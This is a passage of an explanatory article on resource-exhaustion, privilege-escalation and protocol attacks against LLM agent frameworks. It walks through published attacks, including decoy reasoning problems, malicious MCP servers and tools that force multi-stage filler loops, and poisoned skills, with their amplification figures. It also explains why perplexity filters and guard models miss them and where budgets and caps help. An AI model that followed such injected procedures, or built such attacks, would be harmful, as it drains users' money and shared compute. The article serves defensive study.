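# Denial of service, privilege escalation and protocol abuse in LLM agent frameworks

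## What are these attacks, and what do they attack?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools that let it act on, for example, a mailbox, a file system or a website. The agent framework is the software around the model, which runs the tools, stores memory and carries messages. Denial of service, privilege escalation and protocol abuse are three classes of attack on that software. Denial of service can make an agent use up money or computing time. Privilege escalation can get it to do things that the attacker has no right to do. Protocol abuse can exploit gaps in the rules by which agents exchange messages with tools and with one another. Security engineers knew about all three long before language models, but agents also choose their next step by reading text, much of it written by strangers.

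### One request through the agent loop

A user named Ana might have an assistant that can read her email, search the web and run shell commands, which are typed commands to her laptop's operating system. She asks it to find a software company's email announcing a new version of her backup program, look up the installation guide and install the update.

The framework starts by assembling the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) lists its parts: a system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's role and its tools; the user's request; and every tool call so far and its result. The architecture described in *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) also includes stored memory, which outlasts the conversation and might hold a note from last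 month about which operating system Ana uses.

The model uses this context to produce either a final answer or a tool call. Here it calls the email tool, with the company's name as the search term. The model cannot open the mailbox itself. The host does this; it is the trusted program that runs the agent and decides which model and tool calls to allow. The email tool returns the announcement, the framework appends it to the context, and the model receives the whole context again. The model next calls for a web search, and the framework adds the installation guide to the context in the same way. The model then outputs a shell command, which the host runs with Ana's rights on the laptop. On the fourth pass, the model receives the command's output and writes Ana an answer, and the framework may save a note about the new version to memory.

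This cycle is the agent loop. The number of passes is not fixed in advance; in the design that Kim and colleagues describe, the loop runs until the model returns a final answer. Each pass includes everything that came before it, so the model processes early text again at every later step, and Ana pays for it each time. By the time of the shell command, the context holds text from the developer, Ana, the software company and whoever wrote the web page. Any of this text can affect which command the model produces, because every token of the input (a word or a fragment of one) can contribute to the output.

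### Whose rights does the agent use?

A principal is a person, program or agent to which a system grants rights. Ana is a principal on her laptop, which lets her delete her own files. Someone who sends her an email is not a principal on her laptop and can only deliver a message.

Least privilege means giving each component only the rights its task needs. Operating systems and browsers apply it by splitting software into compartments. Kim and colleagues cite the "Rule of 2" from browser design, which forbids combining all three of untrusted data, unsafe implementation and high privilege. An assistant that reads strangers' email and has shell access already combines untrusted data with high privilege. Yet the agents they examined had no such compartments. By default, an agent operated as a single principal with full access to all its tools and data, and could call any tool at any time, even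 while an attacker's text was steering it. Ana's assistant has shell access all day, although her request needs it for perhaps thirty seconds.

Such an assistant can easily become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Suppose the installation guide comes from a fake site and the assistant runs the command printed there. The command serves the attacker's purpose, but it passes every permission check on the laptop because it comes from a program running under Ana's account.

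The best-known route to this result is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in data that an agent reads so that the model follows them. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish a direct form, in which the end user is the attacker and types the instructions in, from an indirect form, in which the attacker owns or supplies outside content that the agent processes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports a broader definition, under which even a legitimate user's input counts if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The fake guide is an example of data injection instead. It doesn't need to contain any instructions addressed to the agent, because Ana asked the assistant to follow whatever guide it found.

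### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) explains that without such a standard, developers had to write separate adapter code for every service and handle its credentials and errors by hand. Under MCP, a tool sits behind a server, and the agent's side can query which services are available, negotiate data formats and request human approval for sensitive operations. Open-source MCP servers already link models to version control systems, cloud databases and 3D design programs. Ana could add a calendar to her assistant by pointing it at a server that somebody else wrote and runs. Whoever runs the server then supplies both the calendar tool's description and its results, which end up in the assistant's context.

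The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard by which agents find one another and delegate tasks. If the backup program needs a new licence, Ana's assistant could find the software company's agent, hand over the task and wait for the result. Unlike a calendar server, which performs a narrow function, the company's agent has its own model, loop and tools, and an owner with separate interests. Ana's assistant cannot see how that agent produced the result. Researchers know less about this kind of traffic. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work published mainly between 2022 and 2025, rates defences centred on the model, such as prompt safety, as well established and research on dynamic interaction among agents as largely exploratory.

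### Effect, location and means

Resource exhaustion attacks consume tokens, money, memory, storage or computing time until service suffers or costs become harmful. If legitimate users can no longer get their work done, this is classic denial of service. In economic denial of service, the agent may finish its task correctly but run up a ruinous bill. In privilege escalation, an attacker gains access or takes actions that nobody authorized. Protocol abuse exploits a gap in MCP, A2A or a similar standard, such as a missing check on who sent a message.

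One attack can have several labels, because the labels describe different aspects of it. Denial of service and privilege escalation describe what the attacker achieves, while protocol abuse describes where the flaw lies. Social engineering describes the method, which is to deceive or pressure whoever can grant access or take the desired action.

Suppose a malicious operator runs Ana's calendar server, and each reply from the server induces the assistant to fetch more entries. This increases Ana's bill, so the effect is resource exhaustion. If the protocol has no rule against such replies, the attack is also protocol abuse. If the operator falsely claims in the replies that Ana's employer has ordered a full audit of her diary, the attack also uses deception. If the replies instead induce the assistant to send Ana's contacts to a stranger, the effect is privilege escalation, but the location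 and means stay the same.

Researchers also classify these attacks in different ways. Ferrag and colleagues group more than thirty attack techniques under input manipulation, model compromise, system and privacy attacks, and protocol vulnerabilities, which mostly sorts them by where they occur. Xu and colleagues sort by whether the threat comes from defects inside the agent, outside adversaries, or the agent's interactions with tools and other agents. They place indirect prompt injection under outside adversaries and social engineering under interactions, and trace the two to different underlying weaknesses. Chhabra and colleagues say that their categories are not mutually exclusive.

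Kim and colleagues define their scope by an attack's effect. They study privilege escalation and exclude denial of service and supply-chain attacks. Because papers categorise attacks differently, a success rate for "protocol attacks" in one may cover much the same attacks as a rate for "prompt injection" in another. A defence that stops privilege escalation may also fail to stop an attack that runs up a large bill.

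### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's options depend on what he can write and where that text ends up. Ana's assistant serves one person, but a shop's support chatbot serves thousands of users, none of whom has the owner's rights. Such a user controls the wording, length, number and timing of his requests. He also sees the answers, so he can adjust his requests and try again. Chhabra and colleagues describe a user who injects instructions directly into a support chatbot to extract sensitive information from internal data sources and perhaps to make the chatbot send emails.

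An attacker who can only write content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, is more limited. The attacker usually does not know when an agent will read the text, and sees nothing of the outcome unless the agent sends something back out. Kim and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, with the user as the victim and tools that work as they should. Even so, Chhabra and colleagues recount that in mid-2025 the EchoLeak exploit against Microsoft Copilot showed that emails containing crafted prompts could cause the assistant to send out sensitive data without any action by the user. If the agent has stored memory, an email can also plant a corrupted note that keeps shaping the agent's behaviour long afterwards.

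The operator of a tool server controls the tool's description and every result, including its length and how long it takes to arrive. The operator also receives the arguments the agent passes to the tool. Anyone who breaks into or buys an honest operator's server gains the same control and access. Kim and colleagues' assumption that tool developers have implemented the tools correctly no longer holds in these cases.

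Whoever runs a peer agent controls the messages it sends, the results of tasks delegated to it, and its account of its own identity and skills. Chhabra and colleagues cite tests by Lupinacci and colleagues which found 94.4% of agents vulnerable to prompt injection, 83.3% to backdoors that work through retrieved documents, and 100% to exploits of the trust between agents. These are percentages of agents, not of attack attempts, and they describe models available by 2025. An attacker in one position can also reach another, because injected instructions can spread from one agent to the next. The author of a single email may therefore end up sending messages through a peer agent that its owner runs in good faith.

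### The classes in the OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains two top-ten lists relevant to agents. The current list for LLM applications is dated August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The list for agentic applications came out in December 2025, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. In a September announcement, OWASP (2026) said that the new LLM edition expands its mappings to other frameworks, including the agentic list.

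SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the LLM list in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of the model's output. Neither list is based on the distinction between effect, location and means, so any placement of the attack classes is approximate.

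| Class | LLM list (2026) | Agentic list (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | Unbounded Consumption (6th) | No entry by that name; nearest is Cascading Failures (ASI08) |
| Privilege escalation | Excessive Agency (3rd), often by way of Prompt Injection (1st) | Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03), Tool Misuse (ASI02) |
| Protocol abuse | Supply Chain (4th), in part | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) |
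| Social engineering | No entry by that name | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), where the target is a person |

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the entry in the previous edition, covers more than resource exhaustion. It applies to any application that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences, an inference being one run of the model on an input. Four of its seven examples are resource exhaustion: floods of inputs of varying length, inputs that repeatedly overflow the context window, unusually demanding queries, and "denial of wallet", another name for economic denial of service. The other three concern the theft of a model or its details. In the entry's scenarios, the attacker sends the requests himself. When an agent reads email, an attacker can also send a message that triggers costly work on an account he has no access to.

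The entry rose from tenth place to sixth in 2026. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security-testing firm, links the risk to reasoning models and multimodal models, which cost more per request, and to agents that turn one request into many operations.

Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third, is a condition rather than an attack. It means that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, which violates the principle of least privilege. Citadelo gives the example of a tool for summarising email that can also send it. If the tool does not run in the requesting user's context, an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection could send mail as any user. The agentic list has an entry closer to an attack, Identity and Privilege Abuse, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as agents unintentionally reusing,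 escalating or leaking inherited credentials or access.

The rankings are based mostly on expert opinion. According to Citadelo, the 2026 edition draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gives this data a quarter of the weight. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not make the top ten. OWASP's explanation, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare or if most victims never noticed them.

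## How can an attacker run up an agent's costs?

Model providers usually charge by the token, with a higher price for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). When someone runs a model on their own hardware, each token instead uses electricity and takes processor time away from other users. An attacker can make the model read or write more, and each extra pass through the agent loop increases both.

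### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose the first model call in a task reads *c* tokens, which cover the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Each pass then adds *d* tokens to the context, made up of the model's tool call and the tool's result. The second call reads *c* + *d* tokens, the third reads *c* + 2*d*, and the *n*th reads *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Over *n* calls the model reads

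*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with its square. If *c* = 4,000 and *d* = 1,000, ten calls read 40,000 + 45,000 = 85,000 tokens. Forty calls read 160,000 + 780,000 = 940,000 tokens, so four times as many calls read about eleven times as many input tokens.

The amplification factor of an attack is the resources a task uses under attack divided by what it uses otherwise. If an attacker got Ana's assistant to make forty calls on a task that normally takes ten, the amplification factor for input would be eleven. Long tool descriptions raise *c*, long tool results raise *d*, and anything that keeps the agent going raises *n*.

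Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. In the forty-call example, only 43,000 of the 940,000 tokens are new, and the other 897,000 are repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price (a hypothetical discount), the forty-call run costs the same as 132,700 ordinary input tokens and the ten-call run the same as 20,200. The longer run then costs 6.6 times as much as the shorter one, down from eleven times. The bill still grows with the square of the number of calls, but more slowly. Caching works only while the earlier text stays unchanged, and it gives no discount on output.

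### Long answers and long reasoning

The older attacks worked within a single call. A model generates one token at a time until it produces a special end token or reaches a maximum length. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, searched for short prompts, 32 tokens by default, that make the end token unlikely. Their search minimised the sum of two terms. The first was the probability of the end token at every position in the text. The second was lower for sequences to which the model assigned high probability, so that a long continuation followed steadily from the prompt. The search needs the model's internal weights, which limits it mainly to attackers who have a copy of the model.

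The attack was tested on 13 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. A model called Samantha, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, averaged 314 tokens of output on ordinary prompts and 3,952 on the attack prompts. LLaMA-30B, with a limit of 2,048, went from 622 to 2,019. Randomness in the model's choice of words weakened the effect. One model reached its limit in 98% of trials at a low randomness setting and in 33% at a higher one.

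Dong and colleagues also rented a cloud service and attacked their own model on it. One attacker among ten users considerably lengthened everyone else's wait. The ordinary requests took no longer to process, but they had to queue behind the attacker's. This is classic denial of service, and it works only if the service has little spare capacity. The maximum answer length also limits the damage each request can do.

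An attacker can also make a reasoning model generate extra reasoning tokens, which it writes before the answer. Providers charge for these tokens but often hide them from the user. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed a decoy problem in a web page or document that the model would read while answering a user's question. The model worked through the decoy before answering the real question, so the victim sees a correct answer that took a little longer. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or the victim's account.

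The best decoys were long tasks made of many small steps that a model can check and redo. Problems that people find hard often worked less well. Three reasoning models averaged 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle and 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Against OpenAI's o1, the attack multiplied reasoning tokens by 14.6, while every answer stayed correct and showed no trace of the decoy. Kumar and colleagues report increases of 13-fold on FreshQA and 46-fold on SQuAD, two sets of factual questions. Their figures for coding agents are less settled, with a maximum of 17-fold in the revised paper's abstract and 12.7-fold for poisoned skill files in its introduction.

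In one of the paper's examples, the attack increased the reasoning tokens used for a question from 384 to 10,624. At the paper's price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, the extra reasoning would cost $2.76. On a cheap model it would cost a cent or so. Many chatbots are free or charge a flat subscription, so the company running the chatbot may bear this cost instead of the user, in which case its customers have little reason to complain.

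### Oversized results, retries and useless repetition

An agent usually keeps what its tools return in its context. A result of *r* tokens that arrives after call *j* is read again in each of the remaining *n* − *j* calls, so it adds *r*(*n* − *j*) input tokens. If a web page puts 20,000 extra tokens into the context after the first call of the ten-call task, the model reads another 180,000 tokens and the total triples to 265,000. The same page after the ninth call adds only 20,000. The attack works without any instructions to the agent, as long as the page is long and the framework keeps its text in the context.

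*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) describes this in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users can extend with third-party skills, which are packages of instructions and helper scripts. OpenClaw puts the instructions of every enabled skill into the system prompt on every call, so a wordy skill costs money even when the agent doesn't use it.

When a tool rejects a call, the model normally corrects it and tries again, which adds a pass, and the context keeps both the rejected call and the error message. Three retries would take the ten-call task to thirteen calls and 130,000 tokens, about 50% more tokens than before. A malicious server can force these retries by rejecting valid calls, and honest tools fail often enough that three errors would not look suspicious. Some waste requires no misleading text. For example, AgentDoS, a 2026 study that Dong and Lu cite, identifies flaws in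 how agent software manages resources.

The simplest way to raise *n* is to make an agent repeat itself. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to the user's request telling the agent to keep repeating its last action. They tested 144 cases in an emulator that used a language model to simulate the tools. The share of failed tasks rose from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents running GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude-2. The paper does not convert these failure rates into costs, but an agent that loops until it reaches its iteration limit fails the task and spends as much as the limit allows.

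The models are long out of date, so the more useful result is how much the attack's success depended on where the instruction came from. Against a working Gmail agent, the looping attack succeeded in 90% of trials when the instruction was part of the user's own request and in 20% when it arrived in an email. For an agent that analysed spreadsheet files, the rate fell from 85% to zero when the instruction was in the file. The attack therefore worked best for someone who could already type into the agent, and a stranger emailing Ana would have been much less likely to succeed.

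The loop can also spread to other agents. Zhang and colleagues had one compromised agent send messages that drew others into repetitive or irrelevant work. Corba, a "contagious recursive blocking attack" from 2025, uses a message that blocks the agent that receives it and gets that agent to forward the message to its neighbours. Each affected agent adds its own costs, so the total depends on how many agents the message can reach. Agents may be vulnerable to such attacks, since *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that deployed agents were prone to conversational loops that consumed resources.

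### One tool call becomes six

A single call cannot produce more tokens than the model's output limit. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets around this limit by spreading the output over several calls. If each call can produce at most *M* tokens, *n* calls can produce up to *nM*. The attacker controls only an MCP server and cannot change the model, the agent's instructions or the user's question. The attack starts only when the agent calls the attacker's tool for a legitimate reason.

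The malicious server returns the same final answer as the honest one but changes the text around it, such as the descriptions of the tool's arguments and the progress and error messages. The new text presents the tool as a procedure with several stages, each requiring the agent to supply a long piece of filler. If the agent abbreviates the filler, the server requests it again. The server returns the real answer after the last stage. Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to improve the wording, trying small edits and keeping those that led to longer runs.

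The experiments tested six models on simple tasks that each needed one tool, with 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The agent ran in a simulator, and the tools returned placeholder values instead of live data. Each model call could produce up to 16,384 tokens and the attack aimed for six tool calls, so the tool calls could contain at most 98,304 tokens in total.

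The table gives average output tokens per query and success rates, each without and then with the attack.

| Model | ToolBench tokens | Factor | ToolBench success | BFCL tokens | Factor | BFCL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% → 96.2% | 195 → 77,052 | 395 | 100.0% → 93.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 | 102 | 94.6% → 80.5% | 770 → 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% → 82.7% |
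| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 | 100 | 95.0% → 83.1% | 389 → 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% → 83.3% |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 483 | 90.8% → 81.2% | 87 → 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% → 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 | 333 | 86.6% → 78.9% | 157 → 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% → 76.3% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% → 84.3% | 950 → 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% → 92.4% |

The paper's headline result is a 658-fold increase in tokens for Mistral Large, from 87 to 57,255. That is the lowest total under attack in the table, and the factor is so large because Mistral Large writes very little when it isn't under attack. Seed-32B has the smallest factor, 66, yet it wrote 85,037 tokens. The factors mostly reflect how much each model normally writes. The totals under attack are far closer together, between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens, as one would expect when every run has the same limit.

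At an illustrative $10 per million output tokens, 57,255 tokens cost 57 cents. Ana would hardly notice that on one query, but a company whose agents handled 100,000 such queries a day would pay about $57,000 a day instead of $87. These figures exclude the cost of input tokens. If the six tool calls were equally long and stayed in the context, the agent would reread a total of about 200,000 tokens of its own filler before it finished. At a fifth of the output price, that adds another 40 cents per query before any caching discount.

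Zhou and colleagues say that success under attack stays close to normal success. That is fair for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, which lost 1.9 percentage points, but it understates the losses for Qwen-3-32B, which lost 14 and 16 points on the two collections, and Llama-DeepSeek-70B, which lost 19 on BFCL. The average loss across the table is about nine points. Under attack, a run counts as a success only if the agent answered correctly and also followed the long procedure, so a correct answer from an agent that ignored the procedure counts as a failure. The drop in correct answers may therefore be smaller than the gap in the table, but not larger.

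An attacker could run up most of the cost without the search over wordings, though less reliably. A fixed template written by hand produced between 32,853 and 71,032 tokens per query. On ToolBench with Qwen-3-32B, the search raised the total from 37,425 to 65,273 tokens and the success rate from 51.3% to 80.5%. For comparison, a version of OverThink placed in the user's question never averaged more than 13,053 tokens.

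The attack also increased energy and memory use. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, total energy use rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours, a factor of 561. Peak use of the key-value cache typically rose from under 1% to between 35% and 74%. This cache is the graphics memory in which a server keeps its intermediate results for text that the model has already processed. Filling more of it leaves less room for other people's requests, so the attack affects anyone who shares the machine as well as the agent's owner, who pays for the tokens. When Zhou and colleagues ran a harmless job alongside the attack, the job's speed fell by between 35% and 66%, depending on the model and the task collection.

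### Loops among registered tools

The attacker in *Beyond Max Tokens* has to control a tool that the task requires. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*. They added 14 malicious tools to an agent's registry, the list of tools available to it, alongside the legitimate ones. The malicious tools were not tied to any particular task. Some required repeated confirmations, some set up rounds of analysis and revision, and some added side work such as listing alternative approaches. Each tool's text presented the next step as necessary, and the last step sent the agent back to an earlier one.

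Each call looks normal on its own, since careful people check their work, but repeating the calls in a cycle runs up the cost. None of the tools needed clever engineering or an automated search.

Lee and colleagues first tested a general-purpose agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. For each query, it had the 14 malicious tools and a new sample of 100 legitimate ones. Across six models and three sets of problems, the malicious tools multiplied token use by 1.04 to 14.59. These figures count both input and output tokens, so they include all the rereading described by the formula above and are not comparable with Zhou and colleagues' figures.

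The attack's effect on accuracy depended on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, five of the six models kept at least 90% of their normal accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 70% to 27%. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, three models fell below 10%, including GLM-4.7, which dropped from 41% to 9%. So the attack sometimes added a hidden charge and sometimes amounted to denial of service, as on HumanEval, where the owner would probably notice the bad answers before the bill.

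The next test used Qwen-Code, a coding assistant in real use, with 44 benign tools and the same 14 malicious ones. It covered seven programming problems that every model could solve under normal conditions. The results were much worse. The median column below comes from the per-problem figures.

| Model | Average tokens, normal | Average tokens, attacked | Factor | Median factor per problem | Runtime factor |
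|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 229.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 45.5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 11.9 | 10.4 |

A single problem skews GLM-4.6's average. It used 123 million tokens, more than the other six combined, while the model's median factor is only 12. The damage was therefore moderate for most problems, with a small chance of much worse. MiniMax-M2, by contrast, did badly in most of its runs. On five of the seven problems it averaged about 8.1 million tokens and 3,000 seconds, which looks like a fixed budget cutting the runs off. Lee and colleagues confirm that they had to force-stop several runs, which produced no output.

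Their limits were also very loose, at 1,000 turns per session and 20 tool calls per turn. With the illustrative values from earlier, a thousand model calls would use about 500 million input tokens, assuming a large enough context window. Stricter limits would have produced far smaller figures.

Surprisingly, an attack can use more tokens when the malicious tools are mixed with benign ones. For GLM-4.7 on HumanEval, the malicious tools alone raised token use 7.6-fold, while the same tools mixed with 100 benign ones raised it 14.6-fold. In most other combinations of model and benchmark, the mixture used about as many tokens as the malicious tools alone, or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that calls to benign tools break up the repetition and make the loop harder to recognise, but they did not test this hypothesis.

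### The attack in a working assistant

Simulators leave out much of what a deployed agent has, such as a long system prompt, a catalogue of skills and a shell. Dong and Lu tested an attack much like Zhou and colleagues' in a full OpenClaw installation with three commercial models. The attacker publishes a skill that appears to fetch information but requires several rounds of "verification" before it releases the result. Dong and Lu used three settings, each requiring longer filler and more stages than the one before. This table gives median figures for a normal request and for the strongest setting.

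| Model | Input tokens | Factor | Output tokens | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 → 218,697 | 16.4 | 267 → 1,273 | $0.019 → $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 → 154,844 | 2.9 | 719 → 3,667 | $0.008 → $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 → 310,394 | 5.1 | 343 → 5,333 | $0.187 → $1.011 |

These factors are far below those in *Beyond Max Tokens*, and the table suggests two reasons. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read more than 60,000 tokens in OpenClaw for an ordinary request, so the attack started from a much larger baseline. Second, the agents could run code. The model was supposed to write out the skill's filler token by token, but the agents often wrote a short script to generate it instead. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so early on, and its input stayed near 150,000 tokens at all three settings. No model wrote more than 5,333 tokens, whereas every average under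 attack in the simulator exceeded 57,000. The comparison is rough because Dong and Lu used different models and settings, but it suggests that the simulator overstates the attack's effect on an agent with a shell.

A later variant changed one required value at every stage so that an agent could not reuse its earlier filler. DeepSeek V4 Flash read the new value each time and updated its script. In a successful run, it still used 3.14 times the normal tokens because the extra stages required extra calls, and it reread the context on each call.

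At the strongest setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent about a dollar, filled its context window, had to compress its history, and never returned the expected result. Dong and Lu call this a costly failure. The run cost the victim more than any other in the table, but it would not count as a successful attack if success required a correct answer.

The dollar figures are upper bounds, because Dong and Lu charged all input at the full list price, although more than 90% of the input under attack came from the cache. If cached input were charged at a tenth of the list price, the attack would multiply input costs by about 3.1 instead of 5.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by about 2.3 instead of 2.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the factor would stay at about 16, because new and cached input grew in the same proportion. Individual runs also varied. One successful Gemini run at the strongest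 setting used 8.9 times the normal number of tokens, compared with a median of 16.4.

A dollar per request is a nuisance, but it becomes more serious if the skill runs on a schedule, which OpenClaw allows. At these prices, an unattended hourly job on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $24 a day instead of $4.50. Dong and Lu turned off scheduled runs during their experiments to protect their budget.

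### What the defences caught

Zhou and colleagues tested several ways of detecting or containing their attack, including a perplexity filter, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model and blocks anything above a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest score of any honest tool description. The thresholds for three detector models were between 39 and 94, but the attack scored between 11 and 15, so the filter didn't block it. It scored low because clear instructions for following a procedure are not surprising text. Dong and colleagues had earlier tried a perplexity filter against Engorgio's odd-looking prompts, but it blocked too many honest users' queries because those queries vary so much.

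Zhou and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether their own behaviour looked suspicious enough to stop, and gave the full record of each run to two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. Each of these checks flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs, although they often flagged runs attacked with OverThink. The low rate is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems, because safety models look for harmful content and a long tool procedure contains none. A monitor that compared token use with the normal level for the task would have recorded 57,255 tokens against a norm of 87. Zhou and colleagues recommend that kind of baseline but did not test one.

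Lee and colleagues tested a defence called NoWait, which stops a model from producing words such as "wait" and "check" that tend to introduce more reasoning. It barely helped, reducing GLM-4.7's token use on the attacked HumanEval tasks from 94.9 million to 93.4 million. NoWait shortens individual steps, but the loops increased token use by adding steps.

Users may notice an attack that the filters miss. In one successful Gemini run, Dong and Lu counted nine extra model calls and 56 extra seconds. This would be fairly obvious in a chat window that displays every tool call, but a terminal that shows only short progress messages could hide it. During a scheduled run, there may be nobody to notice until the bill arrives.

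As the remaining option, Zhou and colleagues set hard limits on the tokens per session and the number of tool calls. The caps reduced the worst-case cost, but the attack still succeeded at a high rate against most models, because the agents followed the procedure as far as the cap allowed and still completed the task. An attack counts as successful if it causes a long run that ends in a correct answer, so a high success rate under a tight cap can go with a small loss. In the illustration at the start of this section, a limit of ten calls would hold the forty-call attack to 85,000 tokens instead of 940,000, but it would also stop a legitimate task that needed twelve calls.

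## Do limits and budgets stop resource exhaustion?

A cap limits the loss from an attack without having to detect it. A host that allows only ten model calls will refuse the eleventh whether a malicious server, a broken tool or a hard question caused the first ten. This helps because an expensive attack can look like ordinary work. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared attacked sessions with harmless sessions that had the same number of steps, and the attacked ones cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much. A monitor looking for unusual bills would have missed most of them.

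For the same reason, a cap also stops legitimate tasks that need more resources than it allows, and an attack can still use everything up to the cap, as the previous section showed.

### What each limit covers

The simplest control is a cap on turns, meaning passes through the agent loop. Popular frameworks such as LangChain, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK have one built in. A cap ends loops among tools but doesn't limit the size of each turn. Twenty calls to a model with a 200,000-token context window can still use 4 million input tokens. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a retry loop with a two-cent budget in three frameworks that limited only the number of steps. All three overspent in all 30 trials, although the trials were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness. Turn caps also cut off long jobs. A cap of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60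 of the harmless 8-to-12-step workflows that Zhang and colleagues tested.

A single cap on tokens or money covers long answers, long reasoning and repeated reading, provided the host counts all of them. How strictly the cap holds depends on when the host checks spending. Suppose Ana's assistant has spent 95 cents of a one-dollar budget and the next call will cost 50 cents. A host that adds up the bill after each call allows it and ends at $1.45, while one that reserves the call's highest possible cost beforehand refuses it. In Khan's retry test, two tools that checked after each call overspent in every trial, while his own library, which reserves first, never did.

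Reserving money for a call can tie up too much of the budget, because the host must assume the longest possible answer. Khan's default estimator set aside four to six times what calls actually cost, so a task could be refused for lack of money it would never have spent. Asking the provider to count the tokens brought the estimate close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

A limit on the size of tool results restricts how many tokens one oversized web page can add. In the previous section's ten-call example, a 20,000-token page that arrived after the first call added 180,000 input tokens. If the host cut every result to 5,000 tokens, the page would add 45,000. An attacker can respond by spreading the text over several results, so the host also needs a cap on calls or total tokens. Cutting results also interferes with legitimate tasks when the important line is at the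 end of a long log or contract.

Timeouts stop tools that hang and runs that occupy a machine for hours. They limit token use only loosely, since a fast model can read many tokens in half an hour, and they cut off slow but legitimate jobs such as compiling a large program. A timeout can also start a new loop, because the agent sees an error and tries again. If the tool had already sent a payment before the call timed out, the second attempt may send it again.

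Rate limits restrict how much one identity, such as a user account or an access key, can request in a given period. They work best against a user who floods a shared chatbot, though he can get around them by opening more accounts. They slow an attack but don't reduce the cost of each session. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack in a burst and at a staggered pace, and each session cost about a third of a cent either way. The staggered pace cut spending from $0.116 to $0.010 a minute, which delays a $10 loss from about an hour and a half to 16 hours. When the attack arrives by email, the requests come from Ana's own account. A limit on that account protects her money, but she can't use her assistant once the attacker has used up the allowance.

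A host can also look for repeated calls, such as calls to the same tool with the same arguments and the same result. This catches simple loops early. It is weaker against loops that pass through several tools or change the wording each time, and it can interrupt an agent that has good reason to check every minute whether a job has finished. Another language model might detect subtler cases, but it also reads the attacker's text. *SHIELD* (2026), a defence of this kind, therefore gives its detector a tight token limit and treats a query that exhausts the limit as suspicious.

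### Removing old tool output

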